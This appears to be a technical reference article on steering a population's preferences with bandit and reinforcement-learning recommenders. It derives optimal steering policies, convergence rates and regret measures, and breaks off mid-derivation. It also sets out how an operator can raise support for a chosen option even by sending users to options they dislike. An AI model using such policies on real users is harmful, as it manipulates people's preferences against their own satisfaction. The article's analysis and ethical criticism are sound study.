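# Steering a population's opinion with bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms: policies, regret and ethics

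## Bandits, regret and populations that change

A recommender system is a program that chooses what to show people, such as films, news stories, restaurants or advertisements. Most such systems learn from people's reactions, and what they show can also change what people like. An operator can use that effect on purpose by picking one option in advance and setting the system to raise the share of the population that prefers it. The methods for doing so come from bandit problems and reinforcement learning, two branches of the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and from simple models of how opinion changes.

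Suppose an online guide covers a town with two restaurants and recommends one to each visitor. The visitor eats there and posts a good or bad review, which sways later visitors. The guide's owner has a stake in restaurant 1 and wants as many people in the town as possible to prefer it. Restaurant 1 is the *target option*, and the fraction of people who prefer it is the *target share*, z. A person who currently prefers restaurant 1 is a type 1 user, and a person who prefers restaurant 2 is a type 2 user. To raise z, the owner needs a *steering policy*, a rule for choosing which restaurant to recommend to each visitor.

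*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) formulates this problem mathematically, and the numbers in our example come from one of its simulations. Type 1 users like option 1 with probability 0.9 and option 2 with probability 0.4. Type 2 users like option 1 with probability 0.2 and option 2 with probability 0.6. The *response rate* b_ij is the probability that a type i user likes option j when shown it, so b_12 is 0.4. On opening day the owner knows none of the four rates and can learn them only by recommending options.

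### Learning by trying

Mathematicians call this sort of task a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In each of T rounds, the player picks one option, or arm, and collects a random reward from it, without learning what the other arms would have given. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) dates the study of such problems to the 1930s. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was medical trials, where each treatment is an arm and each patient is a round. Online advertising and news sites now use the same mathematics, with clicks as the reward.

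Since only the chosen arm yields information, the player has to divide the rounds between *exploration* (trying arms to learn what they pay) and *exploitation* (playing the arm that looks best so far). The usual score for how well a player does this is *regret*. Let μ(a) be the average reward of arm a, let μ* be the highest of these averages, and let a_t be the arm played in round t. Then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)],

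which is the expected reward of playing the best arm throughout, minus the expected reward of the arms the player actually chose.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a two-armed example to show why a player needs to explore. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm B gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4 and each play of A adds 1/4 to the regret. A greedy player tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, B gives 0 on its first trial, and the greedy player never tries it again. Over 1,000 rounds, that player plays A 999 times, for a regret of about 250. The player can also abandon B later, if a bad run brings its average below 1/2. Counting those cases, the greedy player gets stuck on A in one third of long games (if ties go to B).

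One remedy is to favor arms that have been tried less often. The upper-confidence-bound rule, in Slivkins's version, adds a margin of √(2 ln T / n) to each arm's average, where n is the number of times the player has tried that arm. The player then picks the arm with the highest sum. Take the unlucky case again, with T = 1,000. After one trial each, A scores 0.5 + 3.72 and B scores 0 + 3.72, so the player picks A in round three. A's margin then shrinks to 2.63 and its score to 3.13, so the player tries B again in round four. Under this rule regret grows no faster than about √T, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. In the games where the greedy player gets stuck, that player's regret grows in proportion to T.

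The guide's owner has an advantage over the gambler if each visitor's type is visible before the recommendation. This information is called a context, and a problem that includes it is a *contextual bandit*. The player now looks for a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, rather than one good arm. For example, in a town split evenly between the types, sending everyone to restaurant 1 pleases 55% of visitors and sending everyone to restaurant 2 pleases 50%. The *serving policy*, which shows each user the option that user likes most, pleases 75%.

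### When the payoffs depend on what people saw before

In the basic bandit, each arm draws its rewards from a distribution that never changes. For a recommender, this means that what the operator showed users yesterday doesn't affect how they respond to an option today. Steering can only work if this assumption is false, because it relies on earlier recommendations changing how people respond to later ones.

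In the restaurant example, restaurant 1 is the better single recommendation at z = 0.5, pleasing 55% of visitors against 50% for restaurant 2. If a run of bad reviews lowers z to 0.3, restaurant 1 pleases only 41% and restaurant 2 pleases 54%. The ranking flips at z = 4/9. The mix of visitors has changed, partly because of the earlier recommendations, while all four response rates have stayed the same. Seeing each visitor's type tells the owner how that visitor is likely to react, but the recommendation still alters who comes next.

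Nadkarni and colleagues review existing bandit models in which rewards change, either because they drift for outside reasons or because an arm's reward depends on how long ago the player last used it. The player in these models adapts to the changes to collect more reward, whereas an operator steering a population treats the change in the population as the reward.

### Two urns

Any calculation needs a rule for how reactions change z. A standard one in probability theory is the *Pólya urn*, named after the mathematician George Pólya. One draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, a red draw raises the red share to 2/3, and a second red draw raises it to 3/4. Each draw makes its colour more likely to be drawn again, so chance early draws influence later ones, but each new ball counts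 for less than the one before because the urn holds more balls.

In the steering version, each option has its own colour, and z is the share of colour 1. The colour of the drawn ball determines the next visitor's type. Whatever the colour drawn, the urn then gains a ball of the shown option's colour if the visitor likes that option, and a ball of the other colour if not. This is the *decreasing-influence model*.

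The alternative, the *constant-influence model*, comes from the *voter model*, in which people on a network hold one of two opinions and occasionally one of them copies a neighbour. The number of people stays constant, so influence does not weaken over time. Nadkarni and colleagues keep the constant size but replace the neighbours with the recommender. One ball changes colour when a user likes the option their type does not prefer or dislikes the one it does. Otherwise, nothing changes. (The update formula printed in *Influencing Bandits* has these cases the wrong way round, but the paper's verbal description and later results follow the rule given here.)

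Here are three visitors in a row, starting from four balls of colour 1 among ten, with restaurant 1 as the recommendation each time:

| Visitor and reaction | Decreasing influence: balls of colour 1, and z | Constant influence: balls of colour 1, and z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 10, 0.40 | 4 of 10, 0.40 |
| Type 2 user likes option 1 | 5 of 11, 0.45 | 5 of 10, 0.50 |
| Type 1 user likes option 1 | 6 of 12, 0.50 | 5 of 10, 0.50 |
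| Type 1 user dislikes option 1 | 6 of 13, 0.46 | 4 of 10, 0.40 |

The gap between the columns widens with time. After 1,000 visitors the growing urn holds 1,010 balls, and the next reaction moves z by less than 0.001. In the fixed urn a reaction can still move it by 0.10. Nadkarni and colleagues liken the growing urn to a review site such as Yelp, where each new rating shifts a longer record, and they cite evidence that advertising has diminishing returns. Their example for the fixed urn is a tracking poll that repeatedly surveys the same focus group.

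A ball in either urn is a unit of accumulated opinion and need not stand for a person. Both rules also rest on a quite strong assumption, that a bad evening at restaurant 1 can only help restaurant 2. Neither model includes people who are indifferent to a bad evening or who respond by staying at home.

### The population as a state

In a bandit problem, only what the player has learned carries over from one round to the next. When actions also change the situation the player faces next, the usual framework is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible rewards and next states. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to act well in such a process when the probabilities are unknown.

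Steering fits the framework directly. The state is the content of the urn plus the type of the user who has just arrived, the action is the option shown, and the user's reaction determines the next urn. In the decreasing-influence model, the state must include the number of balls as well as the share z, since 5 of 10 and 500 of 1,000 give the same z but the larger urn is harder to shift. The operator therefore has to judge a recommendation partly by how it changes the population. This generally requires planning many steps ahead, but in the two-option steering model the best policy is very simple.

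### Three goals

It is easy to slide between three different aims here, because in everyday talk all of them count as "finding what works".

In bandit research, best-arm identification is the problem of finding the best option. For example, a restaurant critic who only wants to know which place people like best can run a trial, name a winner and stop. Bad dinners during the trial matter only for the time they take.

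An ordinary recommender tries to maximize the total number of likes, so every bad recommendation counts, and regret as defined above measures this. In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019) keep the same aim for a population that changes. On their platform, a success with one option attracts more users who prefer that option. Their benchmark is an oracle that always plays the option with the highest success rate. Under this oracle, the whole population comes to prefer that option over time, so the shift in preferences is large but towards the option that earns the most reward.

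The guide's owner, by contrast, wants support for an option fixed in advance, whatever people think of it, and values likes only as a means to that end. If the owner had a stake in restaurant 2, the same methods would push the town toward restaurant 2, even though a town of only type 2 users is pleased at best 60% of the time and a town of only type 1 users 90%. The two aims can also conflict over a single visitor. For example, a type 2 user might like option 2 with probability 0.7 and option 1 with probability 0.6. The serving policy shows this user option 2. In the decreasing-influence model, showing option 2 adds a ball for option 1 with probability 0.3, while showing option 1 does so with probability 0.6. An owner who wants to raise z therefore recommends the restaurant this visitor likes less. Low regret in the ordinary sense doesn't show that a system steers well, so steering needs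 a different measure.

### Where the steering problem came from

Advertisers have always had this goal, and Nadkarni and colleagues give advertising as their motivation, but its mathematical treatment began in control engineering. In *Manufacturing consent*, Borkar, Nair and Sanketh (2010) studied a network whose members repeatedly average their opinions with those of their neighbours. A controller permanently fixes the opinions of K members and lets them spread. The problem is to choose the K members so that the network reaches consensus as fast as possible. Convergence is faster when the matrix that describes the averaging among everyone else has a smaller largest eigenvalue. In a journal article of the same name, Borkar, Karnik and colleagues (2015) also let the controller change how much weight members give one another, including while the process runs.

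Researchers turned to learning algorithms when they stopped assuming that the controller knows who influences whom. In *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning*, Borkar and Reiffers-Masson (2019) consider a planner, such as a government or the owner of the network, who has a limited budget for influencing selected people and observes only who consults whom. Their algorithms use those observations to learn where to spend the budget. The examples are benign, such as getting people to take the bus or save energy, but the equations don't depend on the aims being benign. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey, gives winning customers in a market and interfering in another country's election as examples of "opinion manipulation".

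Nadkarni and colleagues brought the goal of steering a population's opinion into bandit theory. They believe they were the first to do so in a model where both likes and dislikes affect later preferences. Their model has no network, so people react to the platform but not to each other. Some earlier control work fixed the whole schedule of influence in advance. A bandit algorithm instead uses each reaction to choose what to show next, so it can start steering before anyone knows the response rates.

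## The best steering policy when responses are known

Suppose the owner of the restaurant guide already knows all four response rates, perhaps from years of records in a similar town. The owner then only has to decide what to recommend to each visitor. Nadkarni and colleagues solve this planning problem first, because a learning algorithm also needs a rule for choosing recommendations when the rates are known.

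### One visitor at a time

Each visitor is of type 1 with probability z, and the operator sees the type before choosing what to show. Users like their own type's option at least as often as the other, so b_11 ≥ b_12 and b_22 ≥ b_21. A policy sets p, the probability of showing option 1 to a type 1 user, and q, the probability of showing option 2 to a type 2 user. The serving policy sets p = q = 1.

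In the growing urn of the decreasing-influence model, a visitor adds a ball for option 1 either by liking option 1 or by disliking option 2. The chances are as follows:

| Visitor | Chance of a ball for option 1 if shown option 1 | Chance of a ball for option 1 if shown option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | b_11 | 1 − b_12 |
| Type 2 | b_21 | 1 − b_22 |

The owner wants the larger entry in each row. For a type 1 user, option 1 is better if b_11 > 1 − b_12, i.e. b_11 + b_12 > 1. For a type 2 user, option 2 is better if 1 − b_22 > b_21, i.e. b_21 + b_22 < 1. If either sum equals 1, the two options do equally well for that type.

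Randomizing between the options can't improve on this. The expected number of new balls for option 1 is

z·[p(b_11 + b_12 − 1) + 1 − b_12] + (1 − z)·[q(1 − b_21 − b_22) + b_21],

which is linear in p and in q, so each should be 0 or 1 according to the sign of the bracket that multiplies it. The share z changes how much each type matters but can't change either sign. (The last line of the printed proof has a sign error, with + b_22 in place of − b_22. The theorem itself is correct.)

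Together, the two conditions mean that the operator should show the target option to users whose two response rates add up to more than 1, and the rival option to everyone else. The rule doesn't depend on which option the user prefers. Someone who likes most things will probably like whatever they see next, so the operator shows them the target to get it a like. If someone dislikes most things, the operator shows them the rival, so that their probable dislike counts against it instead of the target.

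In the restaurant example the sums are 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 for type 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for type 2, so the guide sends type 1 visitors to restaurant 1 and type 2 visitors to restaurant 2. The serving policy makes the same assignments, but the owner's motive is different. The owner sends type 2 visitors to restaurant 2 because they are more likely to have a bad evening there (40%) than a good one at restaurant 1 (20%).

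The same rule is best in the fixed urn of the constant-influence model. The target loses a ball when a type 1 user dislikes option 1 or likes option 2, which happens with probability 1 − b_11 or b_12, respectively. It gains a ball when a type 2 user likes option 1 or dislikes option 2, with probability b_21 or 1 − b_22. Minimizing the probability of a loss and maximizing that of a gain leads to the same two comparisons.

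### A dislike as a vote for the rival

The right-hand column of the table depends entirely on the assumption that disliking one option adds support to the other. Without that assumption, showing the rival could never help the target.

This kind of update has a history in medicine. According to *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials*, Wei and Durham introduced the randomized play-the-winner rule in 1978 to assign patients to treatments. An urn holds balls for two treatments, and a draw decides which one the next patient gets. A success on treatment 1 or a failure on treatment 2 adds a ball for treatment 1, and the opposite results add a ball for treatment 2. The growing urn under the serving policy follows the same rule, with "like" in place of "success".

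The people running a trial choose the update rule. When one treatment fails, they have a reason to try the other on the next patient, and they need no theory of how patients think. In the steering model, the same rule is a hypothesis about how people react to a bad meal.

### Where the share settles, and how fast

Two probabilities summarize any policy with fixed p and q. Let d_1 be the chance that a type 1 user's reaction favours option 2, and let d_2 be the chance that a type 2 user's reaction favours option 1:

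d_1 = b_12 − p(b_11 + b_12 − 1)

d_2 = b_21 + q(1 − b_21 − b_22)

In the fixed urn, the target loses a ball with probability z·d_1 and gains one with probability (1 − z)·d_2. These balance when

z = d_2 / (d_1 + d_2).

Gains are more likely than losses below this value and less likely above it. The growing urn has the same balance point. Its next ball is for option 1 with probability z(1 − d_1) + (1 − z)d_2. The expected share of option 1 rises when this probability exceeds z, which again means (1 − z)d_2 > z·d_1.

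The restaurant town has d_1 = 0.1 and d_2 = 0.4, so the target share tends to 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. The starting share affects only the path to this limit. The limit rises with d_2 and falls with d_1, so the one-visitor rule gives the highest limit of any fixed policy because it makes d_2 as large and d_1 as small as the response rates allow. Complete conversion requires d_1 = 0, which is possible only if type 1 users always like option 1 or never like option 2.

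Each visitor closes, on average, a fraction (d_1 + d_2)/N of the gap between z and its limit, where N is the number of balls in the urn (including the new one, if the urn grows). In the fixed urn this fraction never changes, so the gap shrinks exponentially. In the growing urn it gets smaller with every visitor, and the gap shrinks only as a power of time. Writing L for the limit and N_0 for the initial number of balls, Nadkarni and colleagues obtain

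growing urn: z(t) = L + (z(0) − L)·(1 + t/N_0)^−(d_1 + d_2)

fixed urn: z(t) = L + (z(0) − L)·e^(−(d_1 + d_2)t/N_0)

With the restaurant rates and ten balls at the start, halving the gap takes about 14 visitors in the fixed urn and about 30 in the growing one. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 45 visitors in the fixed urn and about 1,000 in the growing one. These times are proportional to the initial number of balls, so an owner who starts with a hundred times as much accumulated opinion waits a hundred times as long.

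These formulas describe averages, and a single town can deviate from them. For the growing urn, Nadkarni and colleagues use stochastic approximation theory, which studies processes whose random steps shrink over time, to show that every run converges to L with probability 1. The clinical-trial literature gives the size of the deviations before then, because any fixed policy turns the growing urn into a play-the-winner urn with failure rates d_1 and d_2. *Chung-type laws of the iterated logarithm for m-fold weighted integrated fractional processes* (Zhang, 2026) gives the relevant law for d_1 + d_2 > 1/2. If d_1 = 0.1 and d_2 = 0.6, for example, this law implies that the share after 1,000 visitors is typically within about two percentage points of its limit.

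In the fixed urn, a single town's share of colour 1 never settles. In the long run, each ball has colour 1 with probability L, independently of the others. If L = 0.80, the share keeps fluctuating around 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for ten balls and 0.013 for 1,000. An operator steering a small focus group can expect to see 0.6 or 0.9 quite often, even though the formula gives 0.80.

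### Why the greedy rule is also best in the long run

The rule is *greedy*, meaning that it maximizes the expected gain from the current visitor and ignores everything after that. In the steering model, giving up immediate gain brings no later advantage, because the best recommendation for each type is the same at every target share. Greedy rules fail in many other planning problems, where a short-term loss can lead to a larger gain later, as when a chess player gives up a pawn for a better position.

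That intuition is good, but it isn't quite a proof. Nadkarni and colleagues prove that the rule maximizes the limiting share, but only among policies with constant p and q. Their proof leaves open whether an owner could do better by changing p and q over time or in response to the current share.

For the growing urn, a short argument rules this out. Imagine two towns that start with identical urns. The guide in one follows the greedy rule, and the guide in the other follows any policy. While the urns match, the greedy town is at least as likely to gain a ball for restaurant 1 from the next visitor, so we can let one random number decide both outcomes so that the greedy town gains a ball whenever the other town does. If the greedy town gets ahead, it leads by at least one ball, and one visitor can reduce the lead by at most one, so it never falls behind. Sharing the random number doesn't change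 the odds within either town. The greedy rule therefore gives the highest expected share and the best chance of reaching any threshold by any date, such as a majority by the end of the year.

In the fixed urn a lead of one ball can turn into a deficit of one, because one town may lose a ball while the other gains one. There we can work backwards from the last visitor. Let Z be the number of balls for option 1. Under the greedy rule, the expected number after one more visitor is

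Z·(1 − (d_1 + d_2)/N_0) + d_2,

which is a rising straight-line function of Z for any urn of two or more balls. At the last visit the greedy rule is best by definition. Since the expected final count rises in a straight line with the count before that visit, the owner's aim at the second-to-last visit is again to have as many balls as possible on average, and the greedy rule is best there too. The same step carries the argument back to the first visitor.

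Operations researchers call such solutions "myopic" and have studied when they are optimal. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* gives sufficient conditions for optimality and applies them to fish farming and to advertising by competing firms. *Easy Affine Markov Decision Processes* describes a broad class of decision problems in which, as here, the best achievable future payoff is a straight-line function of the state.

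A recent result in a different opinion model helps separate the two reasons given above. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) represents each opinion as a number between −1 and 1. People average their neighbours' opinions with a recommendation, which they give less weight if it is far from their current opinion. The best recommendation in this model depends on the person's current opinion, yet the greedy policy is still optimal over every time horizon. The proof again compares two populations. If everyone in the greedy population is at least as close to the target as their counterpart in the other, the same is true one step later. So the greedy policy can be optimal even when the best action varies with the state, as long as a population that is closer to the target than another does not later fall behind it.

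Because the best action for each type of visitor stays the same, the owner can follow the policy without knowing the target share, the number of balls or how much time is left. The policy does require seeing each visitor's type. If types were hidden, the guide would have to recommend the same restaurant to everyone at a given moment, and the better choice would depend on the mix of visitors. With the restaurant rates, recommending restaurant 1 is better for the owner when z is above 0.4, and restaurant 2 when z is below 0.4. The target share would then tend to 0.67, compared with 0.80 when types are visible.

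### Four populations

The rule can take four forms, since each type may see either option. Nadkarni and colleagues simulate one population for each form. The rates are illustrative, not measured from real users. In the table, the limiting shares under steering are theirs, while the remaining shares and all the satisfaction rates were calculated for this reference. The satisfaction rate is the long-run fraction of users who like what they are shown.

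| Population (b_11, b_12, b_21, b_22) | Steering shows type 1 / type 2 | Limiting share, steering | Limiting share, serving | Satisfaction, steering | Satisfaction, serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | option 1 / option 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | option 1 / option 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.85 |
| C (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | option 2 / option 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.167 | 0.625 |
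| D (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6) | option 2 / option 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.171 | 0.657 |

In population A, the restaurant town, the recommendations that best steer visitors also serve them best, so pursuing the owner's goal doesn't make visitors worse off. An observer who saw only the recommendations couldn't tell whether they were chosen to steer visitors or to serve them.

In population B, both types like most of what they see, and the guide recommends restaurant 1 to everyone. Type 2 visitors prefer restaurant 2, which they like 70% of the time, compared with 60% for restaurant 1. Steering still ends with slightly more satisfied visitors than serving does, because it converts some of them to type 1, and type 1 visitors like restaurant 1 90% of the time. Raising the target share from 0.75 to 0.857 moves about 11% of the population from a satisfaction rate of 0.7 to 0.9, which raises overall satisfaction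 by 0.021. The remaining type 2 visitors, about 14% of the population, drop from 0.7 to 0.6, which lowers it by 0.014. The net gain is 0.007.

Steering pleases fewer visitors than serving at first. If the town starts evenly split, steering pleases 75% of the first visitors and serving pleases 80%. In a growing urn that starts with ten balls, steering overtakes serving after about 45 visitors. The comparison also counts a convert's like the same as any other, which is disputable when the system itself converted them.

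In population C, the owner wants people to prefer restaurant 1, and the best policy is never to recommend it. Type 1 visitors dislike restaurant 1 on 30% of their visits, and each bad visit helps restaurant 2. They like restaurant 2 only 10% of the time, so sending them there cuts the chance that a visit helps restaurant 2 from 30% to 10%. The guide also sends type 2 visitors to restaurant 2, because they have a 50% chance of disliking it and only a 30% chance of liking restaurant 1.

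In the long run 83% of the town prefers restaurant 1, and 83% of visitors dislike the restaurant they were sent to. These shares are equal because, when the guide recommends only restaurant 2, every new ball for restaurant 1 comes from a visitor who disliked restaurant 2. The owner therefore can't raise the target share without disappointing a larger share of visitors. In population B, where the guide recommends only restaurant 1, every new ball for restaurant 1 comes from a visitor who liked it, so the target share equals the satisfaction rate.

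The low satisfaction in population C comes from the recommendations, not from the new preferences. If the guide switched to serving once the share reached 0.83, it would at first please 67% of visitors, more than the 62.5% it would have pleased in the long run by serving from the beginning.

In population D, the guide sends type 1 visitors to restaurant 2, which they like 10% of the time, and type 2 visitors to restaurant 1. The type 2 visitors lose nothing, since they like both restaurants equally often. (The serving figures in the table assume that the guide breaks this tie in favour of restaurant 2.) Nearly all the lost satisfaction is therefore among type 1 visitors, the target's supporters, who make up 86% of the town by the end.

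A real guide probably could not run the policies for C and D for long. Five out of six visitors would dislike its advice but keep following it, because the model gives them no way to leave. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that people might come to dislike the recommender itself, but treat this as a separate problem involving rival recommenders.

### If a dislike does nothing for the rival

The dislike assumption is a more immediate reason to doubt the results for populations C and D. In the model so far, every dislike moves someone towards the other option. Suppose instead that only a fraction r of dislikes do, and the rest have no effect. In the fixed urn, showing the rival is then better for the owner only if b_12 < r(1 − b_11) for a type 1 user, or b_21 < r(1 − b_22) for a type 2 user.

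For type 1 users in populations C and D, the first condition is 0.1 < 0.3r, so r must be above one third. For type 2 users, r must be above 0.5 in population A and above 0.6 in population C. If fewer than a third of dislikes help the other option, the best policy in all four populations is to recommend the target to everyone, as an ordinary advertiser would. The advice to hide the target therefore depends on r, which the model fixes at 1 and which only experiments on people can measure.

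At r = 0 the limit d_2/(d_1 + d_2) no longer applies either. The owner recommends restaurant 1 to everyone, likes add to its support, and nothing reduces it, so the target share tends to 1 in both urns. In population C the long-run satisfaction rate under steering is then 0.7, the rate at which type 1 visitors like restaurant 1. It is 0.167 when every dislike counts for the rival.

The serving policy also behaves differently at r = 0. In the fixed urn it changes nobody's preference, because users see only their own favourite and a disappointment has no effect. In the growing urn, if both types like their own option equally often, it produces the classical Pólya urn, in which the final share is random and depends on the starting balls and early luck. Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, study an urn in which each draw adds balls of the drawn colour and, with some probability,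 also balls of the opposite colour. If that probability is above zero, however small, the share converges to 1/2 from any starting point, so the outcome depends on history only when the probability is exactly zero.

In theory, therefore, even a weak tendency for reactions to help the other side fixes the long-run share and erases the influence of the starting point, but it does so extremely slowly. If d_1 + d_2 = 0.05 and the growing urn starts with ten balls, halving the gap to the limit takes about ten million visitors. For a population like that, the limiting share is a poor guide to what an operator could achieve in a realistic time.

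## What regret is measured against when people respond

An owner who doesn't know the response rates will send some visitors to the wrong restaurant while learning them. To compare two learning methods, we measure how much reward each loses through these mistakes, relative to some alternative. In an ordinary bandit problem the alternative is easy to choose, because an arm's average reward doesn't depend on what the player did earlier. In a town whose tastes follow the recommendations, a different recommendation on Monday would have brought different visitors on Tuesday. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for this, and the choice among them can reverse the ranking of two learners.

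### The secret swap

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the environment responds to the player. They model the environment as an adversary who sets a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. The adversary is *adaptive* if the loss can depend on everything the player has done so far. (The word "adversary" is a convention of the field. It need not be hostile, and a town full of diners would qualify.)

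Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t. Ordinary regret against a fixed action y is the sum over all rounds of

f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y).

The second term replaces only the latest action and keeps the player's own history before it. It therefore compares the player with someone who secretly plays y in every round while the adversary keeps reacting to the player's original actions. For the guide, this would mean sending everyone to restaurant 2 while the town's tastes developed as if everyone had gone to restaurant 1.

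Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which is the sum over all rounds of

f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y).

Here the alternative player has used y from the start, and the adversary has reacted to y. The two measures are equal when losses depend only on the current action, as in the basic bandit.

Ordinary regret can be zero in a game where expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In one such game, the player opens with action y with some probability p above zero. The loss is 0 in the first round. In every later round it is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does after the opening. Ordinary regret is zero because swapping the current action never changes the current loss. Expected policy regret is about pT, because a player who had always used another action would have lost nothing. With two actions, a coin toss for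 the opening and 1,000 rounds, the expected loss is about 500. Every algorithm must open with some action with positive probability, and an adversary can penalize that action in this way, so no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary.

Ordinary regret can also be low when an algorithm plays badly. Suppose that one action always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the algorithm does in that round. An algorithm that keeps choosing this action has almost no regret, because it has made all the alternatives equally bad.

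Low ordinary regret and low policy regret can even conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which repeating the same action earns 1/2 per round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but the next round then earns 0, so the switch gains nothing overall. Repeating one action forever is therefore as good as any other play. Yet its ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because in every round a switch would have earned an extra 1/2 if the environment had not reacted to it. Any player who achieves low ordinary regret in this game earns almost nothing. This conflict depends on an environment built to produce it. The same paper proves that low ordinary regret implies low policy regret in a game between two self-interested learners whose algorithms are stable, meaning that a few different moves by the opponent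 change their play only slightly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a more familiar case, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player's payoff per round is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move ("tit-for-tat") get 0.6 in every round. Their ordinary regret still grows linearly, because each would have gained in every round by defecting if the other had kept cooperating. If both players instead keep their ordinary regret low, they end up defecting.

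### Short memories and long ones

No algorithm can guard against every adaptive adversary, so Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider *m-memory-bounded* adversaries, which set the loss from only the current action and the m actions before it. For example, a penalty for switching between actions has m = 1.

Their remedy is to play in blocks, or *mini-batches*. The player gets an action from a standard bandit algorithm, repeats it τ times, where τ is larger than m, and feeds the block's average loss back to the algorithm as the loss of a single round. Actions from earlier blocks can affect the loss only in the first m rounds of each block. After that, the adversary's memory contains only the repeated action, so the loss is the same as if the player had always played it.

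With blocks, the algorithm makes only T/τ decisions in T rounds. Each decision covers τ rounds, so an algorithm with regret of about √J over J decisions loses about τ·√(T/τ) = √(Tτ). The affected rounds add at most mT/τ. Longer blocks increase the first loss and reduce the second. The two balance when τ is about T^(1/3), which makes both about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants that grow with m and the number of arms, blocks would be about 100 rounds long and policy regret would be of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret in an ordinary bandit problem. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, a lower bound published by Dekel and colleagues in 2014 shows that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for this class of problems.

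This result doesn't cover the growing urn of the decreasing-influence model. Each reaction adds a ball that stays in the urn, so the next visitor's type depends on every earlier reaction, and no finite m covers them all. Repeating a policy in blocks doesn't remove the effect of the past either. Suppose the guide in the restaurant town makes mistakes early and then follows the best rule. The gap between its target share and that of a guide that was right from the start halves only when the urn has quadrupled, so a block would have to last about three times as long as everything before it to halve the effect of the past.

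Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to bounded memory in repeated games. An unusual move in round one changes what the other players see and then do, and the effects can continue long after m rounds even if every player has a short memory. Their measure of regret compares the learner with strategies that may respond to the history and change over time. This regret is also linear in the worst case unless one limits how strongly the players' behaviour depends on the past.

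A milder condition is that the opponent's memory fades. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains policy regret of order √T against an opponent who follows one fixed response rule that varies smoothly with the player's policy. The main result assumes bounded memory, and an extension allows unlimited memory if the opponent's dependence on the past fades geometrically. The fixed urn of the constant-influence model resembles the case in the extension, but the growing urn doesn't because old reactions fade too slowly.

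All these results also depend on what the learner is compared with. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) considers comparing the learner with every possible sequence of actions, instead of one action repeated. Bounded memory is then no longer enough to guarantee sublinear policy regret. The two-option steering problem avoids this difficulty because the owner's best policy is one of only four fixed rules.

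### One-step regret

Nadkarni and colleagues measure their learning algorithms in another way. They take the population as it is when a visitor arrives and compare the expected gain in target supporters from the best recommendation with the expected gain from the learner's. Let p* and q* be the best values of p and q, each of them 0 or 1. The one-step regret is

R(t) = z·|p* − p|·Δ_1 + (1 − z)·|q* − q|·Δ_2,

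where Δ_1 = |b_11 + b_12 − 1| and Δ_2 = |b_21 + b_22 − 1|. The formula is the same for both urns.

In the restaurant town, Δ_1 is 0.3 and Δ_2 is 0.2, so a wrong recommendation loses, on average, 0.3 of a ball for a type 1 visitor and 0.2 of a ball for a type 2 visitor. A guide that chooses at random is wrong half the time, so in an evenly split town its one-step regret is 0.125 per visitor.

Nadkarni and colleagues argue that a comparison between two policies is only meaningful if both act on the same population. They add up the one-step regrets over time and prove logarithmic bounds on this sum for their learning algorithms. The sum is a sensible way to check whether a learner has found the right rule, since the one-step regret is zero exactly when the learner recommends the right options. But it has the same weakness as ordinary regret when used to measure how much was lost during learning.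 It compares the learner with an expert who takes over for one visitor, in a population that the learner's earlier mistakes have already shaped. If those mistakes lowered z, the expert also starts from the lower z.

The *final shortfall*, D, avoids this. It is how many fewer target supporters the learner has at the end, in expectation, than a guide that followed the best policy from the first visitor. If we count every change in the number of target supporters as a reward or a loss, D is the policy regret against the optimal steering policy. Shah and colleagues use a benchmark of the same kind, an oracle that plays one option throughout and faces the population that this produces.

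### How an early mistake grows

The relation between R and D is simple, although *Influencing Bandits* doesn't state it and the figures below don't come from that paper. With d_1 and d_2 taken under the optimal rule, the expected gain from one visitor in the growing urn is

z(1 − d_1) + (1 − z)d_2 = d_2 + kz, where k = 1 − d_1 − d_2.

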